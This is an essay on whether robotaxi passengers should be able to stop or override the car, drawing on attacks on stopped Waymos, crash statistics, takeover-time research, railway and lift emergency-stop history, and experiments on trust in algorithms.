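In January 2026 a man attacked a stopped Waymo for about six minutes while three riders sat inside. Staff would not direct the car away while he stood near it. The New York Times reported the case in March.

Six minutes is a very long time in driving, enough for the staff to look at the street, speak to the riders and consult a supervisor. The car stayed where it was because of a decision about when it may move.

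The riders needed a way to make the car go, which a robotaxi does not offer its passengers. Requesting a stop could not help because the car had already stopped, and getting out would have put them on the street with the man they feared.

The riders' interest in leaving was the most urgent. Glass and locked doors protect people for a while, but the riders could not know how long the glass would last or what the man might do if he got through it. The attacker's interests still counted, despite his behaviour. A man who hits a car may be drunk or ill, and a vehicle that pulls away can knock him down or catch his clothing and drag him. An innocent passer-by who stepped in to restrain him could have been hurt in the same way, being just as close to the car.

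Waymo's refusal has a reasonable basis. People often stand close to robotaxis to cross the road, take a photograph or lean on the bonnet, and a rule against driving off when someone is that close protects far more pedestrians than attackers. An employee watching through cameras may misjudge where someone's feet are. If the car then injures that person, the company has caused the injury directly, whereas an attacker who breaks a window is primarily responsible for the damage. This distinction matters less to a passenger beside the window than it may to the company's lawyers.

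The attack of May 2026 was a harder case for the rule. Sherman Watson was in the front passenger seat of a Waymo that had pulled up at a traffic light in San Francisco, late on an empty road. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026), which draws on a San Francisco Chronicle report, describes how two men stopped the car and one grabbed its bumper. The car stayed still, and remote support declined Watson's request to move it while the men smashed the windows and climbed on the vehicle. He reported a possible cut from the glass, later sought therapy, and said he had feared the men would kill him.

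By then the windows were breaking, so the rider was clearly in danger. But moving the car had also become more dangerous for the attackers, since a man on the roof or holding the bumper is more likely to be killed than one standing a metre away. Anyone who decides whether to move a car only by its distance from the nearest person will refuse most firmly when the attack is at its worst.

A taxi driver in the same position could have reversed, crept forward or driven through the red light, and a court might later have asked whether his fear was reasonable. Trained staff could have similar discretion. They could keep the car still when a person is merely in the way, and direct it away slowly, by whichever side is clear, once someone is breaking in. At walking pace, a person on foot can usually step aside, though someone clinging to the car may not be able to. The cameras would record what the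 employee saw, so others could review the decision afterwards. Moving the car would sometimes injure an attacker, and occasionally someone an employee had mistaken for one. But if the car always refuses to move, anyone who has read about these cases knows that he can trap it and its passengers by standing next to it.

Giving passengers a "go" button would be a worse solution. They cannot see all around the car, they may be drunk, and some would press it to get away from a beggar knocking on the window.

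A human driver is not always the safer choice. One rider in Los Angeles felt safer without one. Unlike software, a driver can lose his temper and get out to fight, or open a window to argue, and some passengers have reason to be afraid of him. A locked car that does nothing may be the best place for a rider facing a man who shouts and then wanders off, though it clearly wasn't for Watson.

California's 30-second rule would not have helped him directly, since it covers calls from officials and he was a passenger. But it could help police on their way to the car reach someone able to see the street through its cameras. An officer at the scene would hardly need the manual override, because she would first have to get the men away from the car, and it could then drive off by itself.

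## When a stop or takeover makes people safer, and when it does not

The usual argument for letting passengers intervene is that they may see a danger the machine misses. This argument assumes several things, any of which could be false. The machine has to make dangerous mistakes that a passenger can notice in time and correct. Stopping or taking the wheel has to be safer than carrying on. And since passengers will also intervene when nothing is wrong, the harm they prevent has to outweigh the harm they cause.

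### How often the car is at fault

Driverless cars make dangerous mistakes, as they did in the Bay Area's construction zones in May 2026, but they crash less often than human drivers. A passenger who intervenes is therefore correcting a system that is already fairly good. The most thorough independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund. It counted crashes from 2021 to 2024, excluding those on motorways. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower for all crashes and 81% lower for crashes with injuries.

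It was hard to count the same kinds of crashes for driverless cars and human drivers. Companies had to report almost any contact with a driverless car to the federal government, including scrapes that no ordinary driver would report to the police. Teoh and colleagues started with 977 incidents and dropped about a quarter, mostly because they happened off public roads, were not really crashes, or involved a human driver. For each remaining incident, they asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They kept the 22% of these incidents for which the answer was yes or maybe. The test is subjective, and the results also vary by city. Waymo's rate was only 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

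Waymo reports larger reductions over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It says its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (about 3 instead of about 58).

The size of the reduction depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, but Teoh and colleagues put the figure at 1.27. Part of the gap is because Waymo adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which are presumably busier, whereas Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area. Waymo's injury crash rate there is 90% below its own benchmark and 76% below Teoh and colleagues' benchmark.

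Critics object to comparing driverless cars with human drivers. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human driver a "way too low" bar. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that beating it does not make a car safe. According to Quartz, analysts have also noted that Waymo's data come only from city roads the company had already mapped.

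Empty cars also distort the injury figures, because fewer people can be hurt in a crash when one of the cars is empty. Of Waymo's 64 crashes, 31 involved an empty car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) uses federal reports from all the driverless operators and estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes cause injury.

A passenger's stop button can do little when the car is already standing still, as the Waymo was in 28 of these 64 crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged the Waymo to be the main contributor in only five, and possibly in another five. Jang found a similar pattern across operators. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the driverless car was stationary in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. The exact shares are uncertain because Jang sorted the crashes by type with a language model that matched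 the federal coding only 74% of the time, but the difference is very large.

A stationary car can still be at fault if it has stopped in a dangerous place. A stop button does not help the passenger then, because the car needs to move.

Stopping can also cause crashes. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind only 40% less often than human-driven cars, and there were only 13 such crashes, so the true difference could be zero. A passenger who makes the car stop in its lane adds to the risk of being hit from behind, which automation has reduced least.

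### Whether people notice and react in time

Most of the evidence on how people intervene comes from experiments with drivers. In a typical experiment, the participant sits in a driving simulator and reads, watches a video or talks on the phone while the automation drives. The car then approaches something it cannot handle and alerts the participant to take over. Researchers set the time budget, which is how long the participant has before the car reaches the problem. They then measure the takeover time, from the alert to the first deliberate steering or braking.

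*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases that found a mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with the means of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Four manufacturers recorded 1,143 takeovers in real cars, which took 1.14 seconds on average. The people taking over were probably test drivers already watching the road.

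Average takeover times hide the slow drivers, who matter most for safety. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an experiment in which non-urgent takeovers lasted from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. If a designer allows only for the average time, a fair number of drivers will not yet be in control of the car when that time runs out.

A phone conversation delayed drivers' takeovers much less than heavy traffic did in a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues tabulate. Younger drivers took over in 2.58 seconds on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. During a phone conversation, they took 2.76 and 3.66 seconds. Older drivers were about as fast.

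People can put their hands back on the wheel quickly without knowing what is going on around them. Studies in the review found that the time people took to get physically ready hardly changed between situations. How well they then drove was more closely linked to what they saw and understood. In a 2013 experiment, drivers given five seconds to take over did so in 2.10 seconds on average, and those given seven seconds took 2.89. The review links having less time to overreactions and worse driving, but even drivers given seven seconds had a poor grasp of the situation.

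Based on the warning times that researchers have recommended, Liang and colleagues estimate that a driver needs about 2.65 seconds to take over and another 6 seconds to deal with the problem. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 260 metres in that time. If the warning comes much earlier, drivers may see no problem ahead, take the alert for a false alarm and ignore it.

When the car misses a danger, a passenger is in one respect worse off than these drivers, because no alert tells her to look up. The experiments measure what happens after the car has raised the alarm, whereas a passenger reading her messages in the back seat may not see the danger at all. But pressing a button is much easier than steering, and she does not need to know whether the next lane is free.

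If she takes 2.7 seconds to react at 50 km/h, the car still travels 38 metres before it begins to slow down, and braking at 4 m/s² takes another 24 metres. A stop can help with a danger more than about 60 metres away or with a lasting fault, such as a car that keeps driving on the wrong side of the road, but it is almost useless against a sudden swerve.

### A model of when to allow a stop

Let *p* be the chance that a passenger who presses stop is right about the danger. Let *H* be the harm the stop averts if she is right, and *C* the harm it does if she is wrong. An immediate stop is worth allowing when its expected benefit is greater than its expected cost:

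*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p*/(1 − *p*) > *C*/*H*

The left side of the second version is the odds that a press is justified. The right side measures how bad a needless stop is compared with the harm a justified stop prevents.

In this example, which uses invented figures, a car develops a dangerous fault on 1 trip in 100,000, and passengers notice 80% of these faults. On 1 trip in 1,000, a passenger presses stop when nothing is wrong. Over 100,000 trips, that gives 0.8 justified presses and 100 needless ones, so *p* is about 0.8% and the odds are 0.008. Although passengers notice most faults, more than 99% of their presses are mistakes because faults are so rare.

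If the car pulls over to the kerb, a needless stop causes little more than a delay. With *C* at a thousandth of *H*, the stop is easily worth allowing. But if the car halts in a motorway lane, someone may drive into it, and with *C* at a twentieth of *H*, the stop does more harm than good. The table shows both cases and the effect of changing some of the assumptions.

| Invented case | Odds that a press is justified | *C*/*H* | Worth allowing? |
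|---|---|---|---|
| Kerbside stop | 0.008 | 0.001 | Yes |
| Stop in a motorway lane | 0.008 | 0.05 | No |
| Kerbside stop that comes too late for 9 faults in 10 | 0.008 | 0.01 | No |
| Motorway stop after a staff check that halves the harm averted | 0.144 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Kerbside stop with a fault on 1 trip in 1,000,000 | 0.0008 | 0.001 | No |

The first two rows make the kerbside stop look better than it is, because they assume that both stops prevent the same harm. A car that needs half a minute to find a space will often crash or pass the danger safely before it gets there. The third row accounts for this, and the kerbside stop narrowly fails.

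In the fourth row, an employee speaks to the passenger before the car stops. The employee lets through 90% of the justified presses but only 5% of the needless ones, which raises the odds to 0.144. The motorway stop now passes, even if the delay halves the harm averted. This is a good argument for Zoox's confirming call, as long as someone answers quickly.

A control that takes some effort to use has a similar effect. For the motorway stop to pass without a staff check, passengers would have to use it needlessly on no more than about 1 trip in 6,250. They will press a button beside the reading light more often than that, but a lever that they have to pull firmly all the way, like the Cybercab's, might keep needless use low enough. Robotaxi companies could work out the real rate of needless use from their own logs.

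The last row may be closest to the truth. Waymo's cars were the main or possible main contributor to 10 crashes in about 50 million miles. If an average trip is five miles, another invented figure, that is one crash per million trips. Faults are more common than crashes, since a car can drive through a row of cones without hitting anyone, but the average fault does less harm than the average crash. As the cars get safer, a growing share of stop button presses will be mistakes, which weakens the safety argument for having the button.

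A single value of *p* also lumps together very different passengers. Someone who sees smoke coming out of the dashboard is almost certainly right to want to stop, while one who dislikes the way the car merges is probably wrong. Companies therefore have good reason to ask why a passenger wants to stop.

### How railways and lifts handled the same choice

Japan's national railway twice changed its policy on whether a train in trouble should stop, both times after a disaster. In 1951 a fire at Sakuragicho station killed 106 people, many of them trapped in the carriages. The railway then fitted emergency handles so that passengers could open the doors themselves. On 3 May 1962 a passenger train struck a derailed freight train near Mikawashima station in Tokyo. The crash injured only 25 people, but passengers used the handles to get out and walked along the neighbouring track. Almost six minutes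 later, another train hit them and the wreckage. The accident killed 160 people, according to Nakao's *Multiple train collision at Mikawashima*. The railway, which had told crews not to stop unless absolutely necessary, then told them to stop as soon as any accident happened.

The new policy did not suit tunnels. The Hokuriku Tunnel is almost 14 km long, and trains normally take about ten minutes to go through it. On 6 December 1969 the crew of a sleeper train discovered a fire near the middle. The driver broke the rule and kept going, while the crew moved passengers away from the burning carriage. The train stopped just outside the tunnel, where firefighters put out the fire. Nobody was hurt, but the railway punished the driver.

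On 6 November 1972 passengers on another night train in the same tunnel reported a fire in the dining car. This driver followed the manual and stopped 5.3 km from the entrance. The crew failed to put out the fire and then tried to uncouple the burning carriage. About half an hour after stopping, they decided to drive out, but the power failed within minutes. Carbon monoxide killed 30 people, and 714 others were injured. *The study of evacuation of trains in case of fire* (Hisamune and Nakayama, 2015) calculates that the train could have been outside in five to ten minutes, and suggests that the driver obeyed the rule because of what had happened to his colleague.

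The passengers in 1972 were right about the fire, but stopping the train still made things worse. In the model's terms, *H* was negative, so even a *p* of 100% would not have justified stopping there. Nakao's *Train Fire in Hokuriku Tunnel* records that after the fire, the railway told drivers to leave a tunnel before stopping if the train could still run. The railway also withdrew the first driver's punishment.

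European passenger alarms let train drivers make this kind of judgement. *Railway applications* (iTeh Standards, 2014) summarises the standard, EN 16334. A passenger who pulls the alarm alerts the driver, who may keep the train moving or stop it at a safe location. The train stops automatically only if it is at a platform or the driver does not acknowledge the alarm. BSI, the British standards body, gives the same aims for main-line trains. Both exceptions make sense because a needless stop at a platform does little harm and people can get off there, while a driver who does not respond may be unable to.

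On French high-speed trains, the passenger alarm sounds in the driver's cab and throughout the train. A conductor then finds out which coach it came from and why, and the driver does not stop for a minor problem, according to SNCF's *Train alarm system*. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Passenger alarm* lists "emergency brake override" among the subjects of the agency's alarm requirements. Such an override lets a driver prevent the alarm from halting the train in an unsafe place.

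For city railways, a separate part of the European standard covers alarms that connect passengers to either the driver or a control centre, according to iTeh Standards' *Railway applications*. A driverless metro has to rely on the control centre. After an alarm on a driverless metro, it is usually sensible for the train to continue to the next station, which is only a minute or two away and has a platform, lighting and stairs. A passenger who gets out between stations could touch a live rail.

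As with a train alarm, a passenger who taps "Pull over" in a robotaxi is asking for a stop, and the vehicle stops further on. But a train passenger can tell a person that there is smoke in a coach, and that person can judge whether to wait for the next station. The robotaxi's software receives the same tap whether the passenger feels sick or has seen a child in the road.

Lift regulators took the emergency stop switch away from most passengers. The Florida Administrative Code's *Emergency Stop Switches and In-Car Stop Switches* allows an enclosed passenger lift to have a public emergency stop switch only if it dates from before 14 May 1979, and even then the owner can get permission to remove the switch. In new lifts of this type, the switch needs a key or sits behind a locked cover. *Peek-a-Boo*, in the fire-service magazine Firehouse, describes this as normal in American lifts.

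Florida's rule gives no reason, but its exception suggests one, since lifts with openings in their walls must keep the switch. A passenger in one of these lifts can see the shaft and could catch a sleeve in it, so she may well have a good reason to stop. In a closed lift, she can see almost nothing that would justify a stop, and stopping between floors traps everyone inside. People also press the switch by mistake. *Emergency situations*, by the lift maker Schindler, advises building staff who find a stalled lift to check for this first.

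California still requires an emergency stop switch in every special access lift, including wheelchair platforms, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Emergency Stop Switch*. The rule dates from 1986. These lifts move slowly over short distances, often in the open, so the rider can see a problem coming, and stopping has few drawbacks.

A robotaxi falls between the two kinds of lift. Its passenger can see the road, as the rider of an open platform can see the floor, but the car moves much faster and has traffic behind it. There is a good case for an immediate stop on a quiet street at 25 km/h. At motorway speed, the same control could make the car pull over instead, as Tesla's door lever already allows.

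### The worth of being able to leave

The model counts a press as needless unless there is a dangerous fault, which is unfair to many passengers. A woman may want to get out because she is about to be sick, another passenger is frightening her, the car is taking her somewhere she does not want to go, or she has changed her mind. A taxi driver would stop for any of these reasons, and few people would accept one who refused.

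Let *L* be the average value, per press, of being able to leave. A stop is then worth allowing when *pH* + *L* > (1 − *p*)*C*. In the table's last row, faults were so rare that a kerbside stop was not worth allowing, but *L* needs to be only about a five-thousandth of *H* to reverse that result. For the stop in a motorway lane, *L* would have to be about a twenty-fourth of *H*, which is a lot if *H* includes people's lives. So being able to leave easily justifies a kerbside stop, even in a very safe car, but does not usually justify a stop in fast traffic.

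The model also does not account for who would be harmed. Much of *C* falls on people outside the car, such as a motorcyclist who comes round a bend and finds it stopped in the lane. The passenger may be willing to take that risk for herself, but the motorcyclist has no say. Pressing stop may also make a passenger trust the car more or less on her next trip, which the model leaves out.

Finally, the people in charge can be wrong about whether it is safe to leave. In May 2011 a train caught fire and stopped in a tunnel in Hokkaido. Eleven minutes after it stopped, as smoke filled the carriages, a conductor told the control centre that the passengers should get out, according to Mass Transit's *Sapporo*. The control centre told him to wait and keep the doors shut, because the tunnel would fill with smoke anyway. The manual required someone to see the fire before an evacuation, and the driver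 had climbed down to look but saw no flames.

Hisamune and Nakayama report that the passengers in Hokkaido left the train on their own initiative and all survived. The train burned out, and the transport ministry later ordered the railway to improve because its crew had not guided the evacuation properly. At Mikawashima, passengers who let themselves out had walked into the path of a train, so letting passengers open the doors does not guarantee their safety. The Hokkaido passengers could see the smoke around them, while the staff who told them to stay were elsewhere.

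## Whether being able to intervene makes people trust the machine

A stop button may affect even passengers who never press it, because some people may only be willing to ride in a car they can stop. Driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, so if a button led more people to ride in them, it could prevent injuries even if pressing it never prevented a crash. This argument holds only if being able to intervene makes people trust the car more, and if the car is safe enough to justify that trust.

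### Feeling in control and being in control

Trust in a machine is the attitude that it will help a person achieve her goals when she is vulnerable and cannot be sure of the outcome. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust* (Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from the researchers Lee and See. Perceived control is a person's belief that she can influence what the machine does, and perceived safety is her belief that it is unlikely to hurt her. Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the machine and depends on how reliably it does what people count on it to do.

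If a taxi company put a large red button in its driverless cars but never connected it, passengers who saw the button might feel safer and more in control, and trust the car more, even though the car would drive exactly as before. When a control works but passengers don't know about it, they can do more than they think.

Other features can also raise trust without changing how a car drives. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (Deng and He, 2026) describes a virtual reality experiment in which Brandt and colleagues varied how a robotaxi communicated with its passengers. Trust was higher with text and speech than with text alone, and higher still with a human avatar. Deng and He's interviewees, who had all used real robotaxis, said the rides gave them a sense of control and freedom, although none of them was driving. The blind passengers in Ma and colleagues' study did not equate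 control with driving either.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Otherwise, people may rely on a machine that is likely to fail them (overtrust) or avoid one that would serve them well (undertrust). Researchers would have to test a control on both a good machine and a bad one to find out whether it improves calibration. If it raises trust equally in both, people are no better at telling which machine to rely on.

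### The forecasting experiments

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016; published in *Management Science* in 2018) reports well-known experiments on whether a little control makes people accept a machine. "Algorithm aversion" is people's reluctance to use an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even if it does better than they do. The experiments used a simple statistical model and did not involve vehicles, so they are now mainly of historical interest, though researchers still build on them.

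Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to estimate how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Participants could rely on their own estimates or on those of a model that they had been told was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate estimates earned a larger bonus. The researchers randomly varied what participants could do with the model's estimates. The first experiment had 288 participants in a university laboratory, and the second had 816 online.

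| What participants could do if they chose the model | Chose the model, first experiment | Chose the model, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Replace 10 of its 20 forecasts | 73% | Not tested |
| Adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Adjust each forecast by up to 5 percentiles | Not tested | 71% |
| Adjust each forecast by up to 2 percentiles | Not tested | 68% |

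The control in the last row lets people change the model's forecasts only slightly. An adjustment of 2 percentiles could remove at most about a ninth of the model's average error, and people who had this option adjusted by only 1.33 percentiles on average. Even so, offering it raised the share who chose the model by 21 percentage points.

In a third experiment, with 818 people, half the participants had to accept the model's first ten forecasts unchanged, while the rest could adjust them. Those who could adjust them were more satisfied. Everyone then chose a method for a second round. Of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts, 30% chose to use the model without changing anything, compared with 12% of the others. Being able to adjust the forecasts seems to have made people more willing to rely on the model alone. But the others had made no forecasts in the first round, so they had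 not found out how inaccurate their own would be. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference.

These experiments are better evidence about acceptance than about trust. In the first two, Dietvorst and colleagues found no interesting differences between the groups in how confident people were in the model, although the groups' choices differed a great deal. People may have trusted the model no more than before but wanted a way to correct it. The effect also appeared with human forecasts. In a further experiment with 2,014 people, being able to adjust forecasts raised the use of another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and of the algorithm's from 46% to 69%.

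Later experiments have mostly found the same effect, though not always as large. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals. When participants could adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose to use it, compared with 51.1% when they could not. Showing people how the model worked made little difference (63.9% against 60.2%), and the study was too small to rule out chance as the cause.

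Two other studies give less support. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, repeated the adjustment experiment and also let some people help set up the model. Choosing the training algorithm made people more willing to use the model, but choosing the input data did not. Cheng's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports that the results only "partly confirm" the earlier findings on adjustment, and also reports problems reproducing them.

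Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, gave 292 people the same maths-test task but let them choose between the model and another person. Participants knew that both were equally accurate on average. They chose the model 66% of the time even when they could not change its answer, and only 7 percentage points more often when they could. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had chosen between the model and themselves, so some of their apparent distrust of machines may have been confidence in their own judgement.

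Being able to adjust the model's forecasts improved people's results mainly because it led more of them to use the model. In Bohlen and colleagues' study, participants who could adjust the forecast by up to 50 bicycles were off by about 110 on average. Those who could not adjust it were off by 128, because fewer of them used the model. The model's own average error was about 80. Dietvorst and colleagues also note that participants often made the model's forecasts worse. A robotaxi's stop button could have the same mixed effect if it led more people to use a safer form of transport but some of them then stopped the car needlessly.

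The comparison with robotaxis is limited because the forecasters had only a small bonus at stake and could correct one answer, then keep using the model for the next. A passenger who requests a stop ends the trip. Changing the route or the drop-off point is closer to what the forecasters did, so if their behaviour carries over to cars, offering those choices may increase acceptance more than offering an emergency stop.

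### Imagined, simulated and real rides

In *I don't like things where I do not have control*, Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025) showed 206 licensed drivers computer-generated images of two journeys and asked them to imagine sitting in the driver's seat. On a motorway, another car merged dangerously from the right. On an empty suburban street, the car slowed to 20 km/h for no visible reason, and then a school came into view. At each stage, participants chose what to do, from letting the car continue to taking over the driving.

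People who trusted the car more left more of the driving to it (a correlation of 0.58). Those who trusted it on the motorway also tended to trust it in the suburbs, but how much of the driving they left to it on the motorway did not predict how much they left to it in the suburbs. Trust therefore seems to be a fairly stable attitude, whereas the wish to intervene depends on the situation, so someone who trusts a car in general may still want to take over near a school.

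The title quotes one participant, and only 14 of the 206 wrote comments. Another commenter would have been "happier that I can take over if necessary", while a third planned to leave the driving to the car after testing it enough. Every participant could take over, so the study cannot show how trust would differ without that option. Tanevska and colleagues call their analysis preliminary.

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) measured both what people did and how they felt. They put 24 people aged 23 to 36 in a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset. The simulated car steered itself past slower traffic on a country road. In every automated trial, it also steered towards a motorcycle without warning, and the driver had to prevent a collision. In one mode, the driver and the system both applied force to the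 wheel to steer together. In the other, the system gave up control when the driver applied enough force.

With shared steering, people reacted faster and felt more in control. But once George and colleagues accounted for the steering mode and other behaviour, slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control, the opposite of what they had expected. They suggest that reacting late requires a larger correction, which may make drivers more aware of their own part in the steering. If so, drivers could feel most in control after coming closest to hitting the motorcycle.

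Participants also rated how well the car understood their intentions. The car followed a recorded path and could not understand or adapt to anyone, but participants felt better understood when their steering conflicted less with the system's. Of 15 expected links between behaviour and feelings, the data supported only this one. The sample was small and participants could not brake, so the results may not apply to ordinary driving, but they are still a good reason not to assume that people who feel in control actually are.

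Avetisyan and colleagues had 70 participants watch videos of real driverless rides at a desk. In one video, the car drove smoothly. In the other, it could not get through a construction zone, remote staff gave it incorrect guidance, and nobody clearly explained the problem. Before watching, some participants saw a warning that self-driving vehicles crash more than twice as often as human drivers, some saw claims about the vehicles' safety benefits, and some saw neither.

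The warning lowered trust at first, but after the videos it no longer made a significant difference. The ride people watched mattered much more, with trust about 1.8 points higher on a seven-point scale after the smooth ride than after the faulty one. Increased confidence accounted for nearly half of this effect, and reduced anxiety for about a sixth. Nobody could intervene in either ride, so control cannot explain the difference. But the faulty ride combined bad driving with bad help from staff, and the study cannot separate their effects.

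In most earlier experiments on robotaxi design, people rode in simulated driverless cars. Some used a "Wizard of Oz" set-up, in which a hidden human drives and passengers are supposed to believe that the car is driving itself. Deng and He describe one such test by Lim and colleagues, in which nine participants wanted trip information on a screen, voice control and an easy way to escape in an emergency. Yoo and colleagues used the same method to find out what made passengers anxious, and their proposed remedies included an emergency stop and speed control. These studies help identify what people want, but a request for a control is not evidence that having it would increase trust.

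There is also some evidence for giving passengers trip information. According to Deng and He, Gu and colleagues found that detailed written explanations helped to keep passengers' sense of safety stable during incidents. Bohlen and colleagues found that explanations hardly affected whether people chose a model, but their forecasters saw a general description of the model before using it, whereas a passenger whose car has just braked hard wants to know why.

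In October and November 2025, Deng and He interviewed 18 people who had used robotaxi services in Chinese cities, and the researchers also took 22 rides themselves. The interviewees disagreed about safety. Some were anxious about having less control, while others thought robotaxis safer than human drivers because the cars drove cautiously, obeyed the law and could not get into an argument with them. Many complaints were about inflexible pick-up points and overcautious driving. Interviewees were also unsure what to do in an emergency, which suggests that a control does little to make people feel in control if nobody has explained it.

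### What ridership shows about trust

Low enthusiasm in surveys evidently did not prevent robotaxi use from growing rapidly. Avetisyan and colleagues cite consumer figures in which the share of respondents who preferred fully automated vehicles fell from 35% in 2020 to 26% in 2021. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, launched in several cities in 2022 and had provided 17 million rides by November 2025, according to Deng and He.

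Riding in a robotaxi is weak evidence that someone trusts it. Deng and He's interviewees first tried robotaxis mainly because they were cheap, someone they knew had recommended them, or they were curious. A person may take a cheap taxi while feeling uneasy about it, just as some people fly despite being afraid.

Total rides are also a poor measure of how many people are willing to ride. Twelve of the 18 interviewees had taken five rides or fewer, while two had taken at least 167 between them, more than all the others combined. If a company's customers follow a similar pattern, its trip numbers could rise quickly because a few enthusiasts use the service for everything.

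People who stop riding are harder to study. Deng and He interviewed only people who had taken a robotaxi in the past six months, so someone who had a frightening ride a year earlier and never went back could not take part. Their participants were also all under 30. Robotaxi companies could learn much more from their own records by comparing how often passengers return after trips with and without an incident. They could also check whether passengers who pressed stop during an incident were more likely to return than those who did not.

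### Whether control or a smooth ride earns trust

If having control makes people trust a machine, they should be more willing to use one they can adjust, even before they have any experience of it. The forecasting experiments support this, at least for acceptance. A good ride should also raise trust among people who have no control, as it did for Avetisyan and colleagues' viewers, if trust comes from smooth experience. Both claims can be true, since control could help persuade someone to take a first ride, and the quality of that ride could then determine whether she takes another.

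Deng and He's interviews only partly fit this account. Experience of riding did shape trust, along with regulation and the car's safety features, but control was not among the main reasons for taking a first ride. But everyone they interviewed had been willing to get into a robotaxi, and the people who care most about control may be those who have refused to try one.

Control may also matter more when passengers feel vulnerable. Liu and colleagues, whose work Deng and He summarise, found that people who used robotaxis at night relied more on perceived control of the ride and the company's reputation, while daytime users cared more about comfort. This difference could explain why some studies find control important and others do not.

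She may also need a different control from the one she has, as the riders did when a man attacked their stopped Waymo in January 2026. Someone who finds this out during an attack may stop trusting the company as well as the button.

Among people who already ride, smooth experience probably does more than controls to build trust. Passengers may still rely on knowing that a control is there, even if they rarely use it. A direct test would put passengers in driverless taxis that were identical except that only some had a working stop control, and track how often they rode again. Neither Deng and He's interviews nor the experiments by Tanevska, George and Avetisyan and their colleagues did this.

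### Too much trust, and buttons that suggest danger

Smooth rides can lead passengers to trust a car more than they should, because serious failures are too rare for one passenger to notice a pattern. Suppose a car failed dangerously on 1 trip in 1,000, which would be terrible for a taxi service. A passenger would still have about a 90% chance of taking 100 trips without a failure. She would reasonably feel that she knew the car well, but she could hardly tell it from one a thousand times safer. The records of a whole fleet are a much better guide to rare dangers than anyone's own rides.

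Having control does not reliably correct overtrust. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, people who could adjust recommendations were more confident in their final predictions (48 points out of 100, compared with 41). But they were less likely to adjust the recommendations with the largest errors, and tended to change them less when they did. Tse, Hanaki and Mao found in a stock price experiment (*Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*) that people who were free to change an algorithm's forecasts relied about equally on good and bad algorithms if they had no chance to practise first.

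A robotaxi passenger has no duty to watch the road, so the main danger of overtrust is different for her. She may leave her seat belt off, never learn how the door opens, or choose a worse company's car because it has more reassuring buttons. She may also overtrust the stop button, expecting it to halt the car at once, and conclude that it is broken when the car drives on for half a minute to find a safe place to stop.

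Designers may also worry that a prominent emergency button makes passengers think the car is dangerous. *The Effect of Robo-taxi User Experience on User Acceptance* (2020) gives this worry some indirect support. In its field test, a safety guard rode in the robotaxi and could help with the driving. Passengers who believed the car had done more of the driving itself felt less uncomfortable (a correlation of −0.38). Signs that a human might need to step in may therefore have unsettled people, or nervous passengers may have been quicker to suspect that the guard was driving. The results for nervousness and fear were similar but not statistically significant.

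Avetisyan and colleagues' experiment suggests that any such alarm may not last. They explicitly warned participants about crashes, which is a much stronger signal than the hint a red button might give, yet the effect had largely gone after participants watched two short rides. If a button works the same way, it might put off a few first-time passengers but make little difference to regular ones.

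Hiding the control to avoid frightening people would be a poor solution, because a passenger who needs it may have only seconds to find it. Labelling it "Pull over at the next safe place" could help with both problems, because that sounds less alarming than "EMERGENCY" and tells the passenger what the car will do.

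## Choosing a human instead of the machine

Some people would rather have a person do the job than have a better way to stop the machine. Their power to opt out can be a ban, a right to refuse or just a choice of supplier.

A ban with exceptions forbids organisations from letting a machine decide alone, except in listed cases, so it protects even people who have never heard of it. Under a right to refuse, the machine decides unless someone objects. Without either, a person can only look for another supplier, such as a taxi company that still has human drivers.

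Suppose software screens 10,000 applicants for rented flats, and 2% of them would bother to object. If automated screening were banned, a person would consider all 10,000 applications, compared with 200 if applicants had a right to refuse it. If applicants can only choose between landlords, the number depends on how many landlords still read applications themselves. It could be close to zero in a city where most landlords buy the same software.

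### Europe's ban and its exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement.

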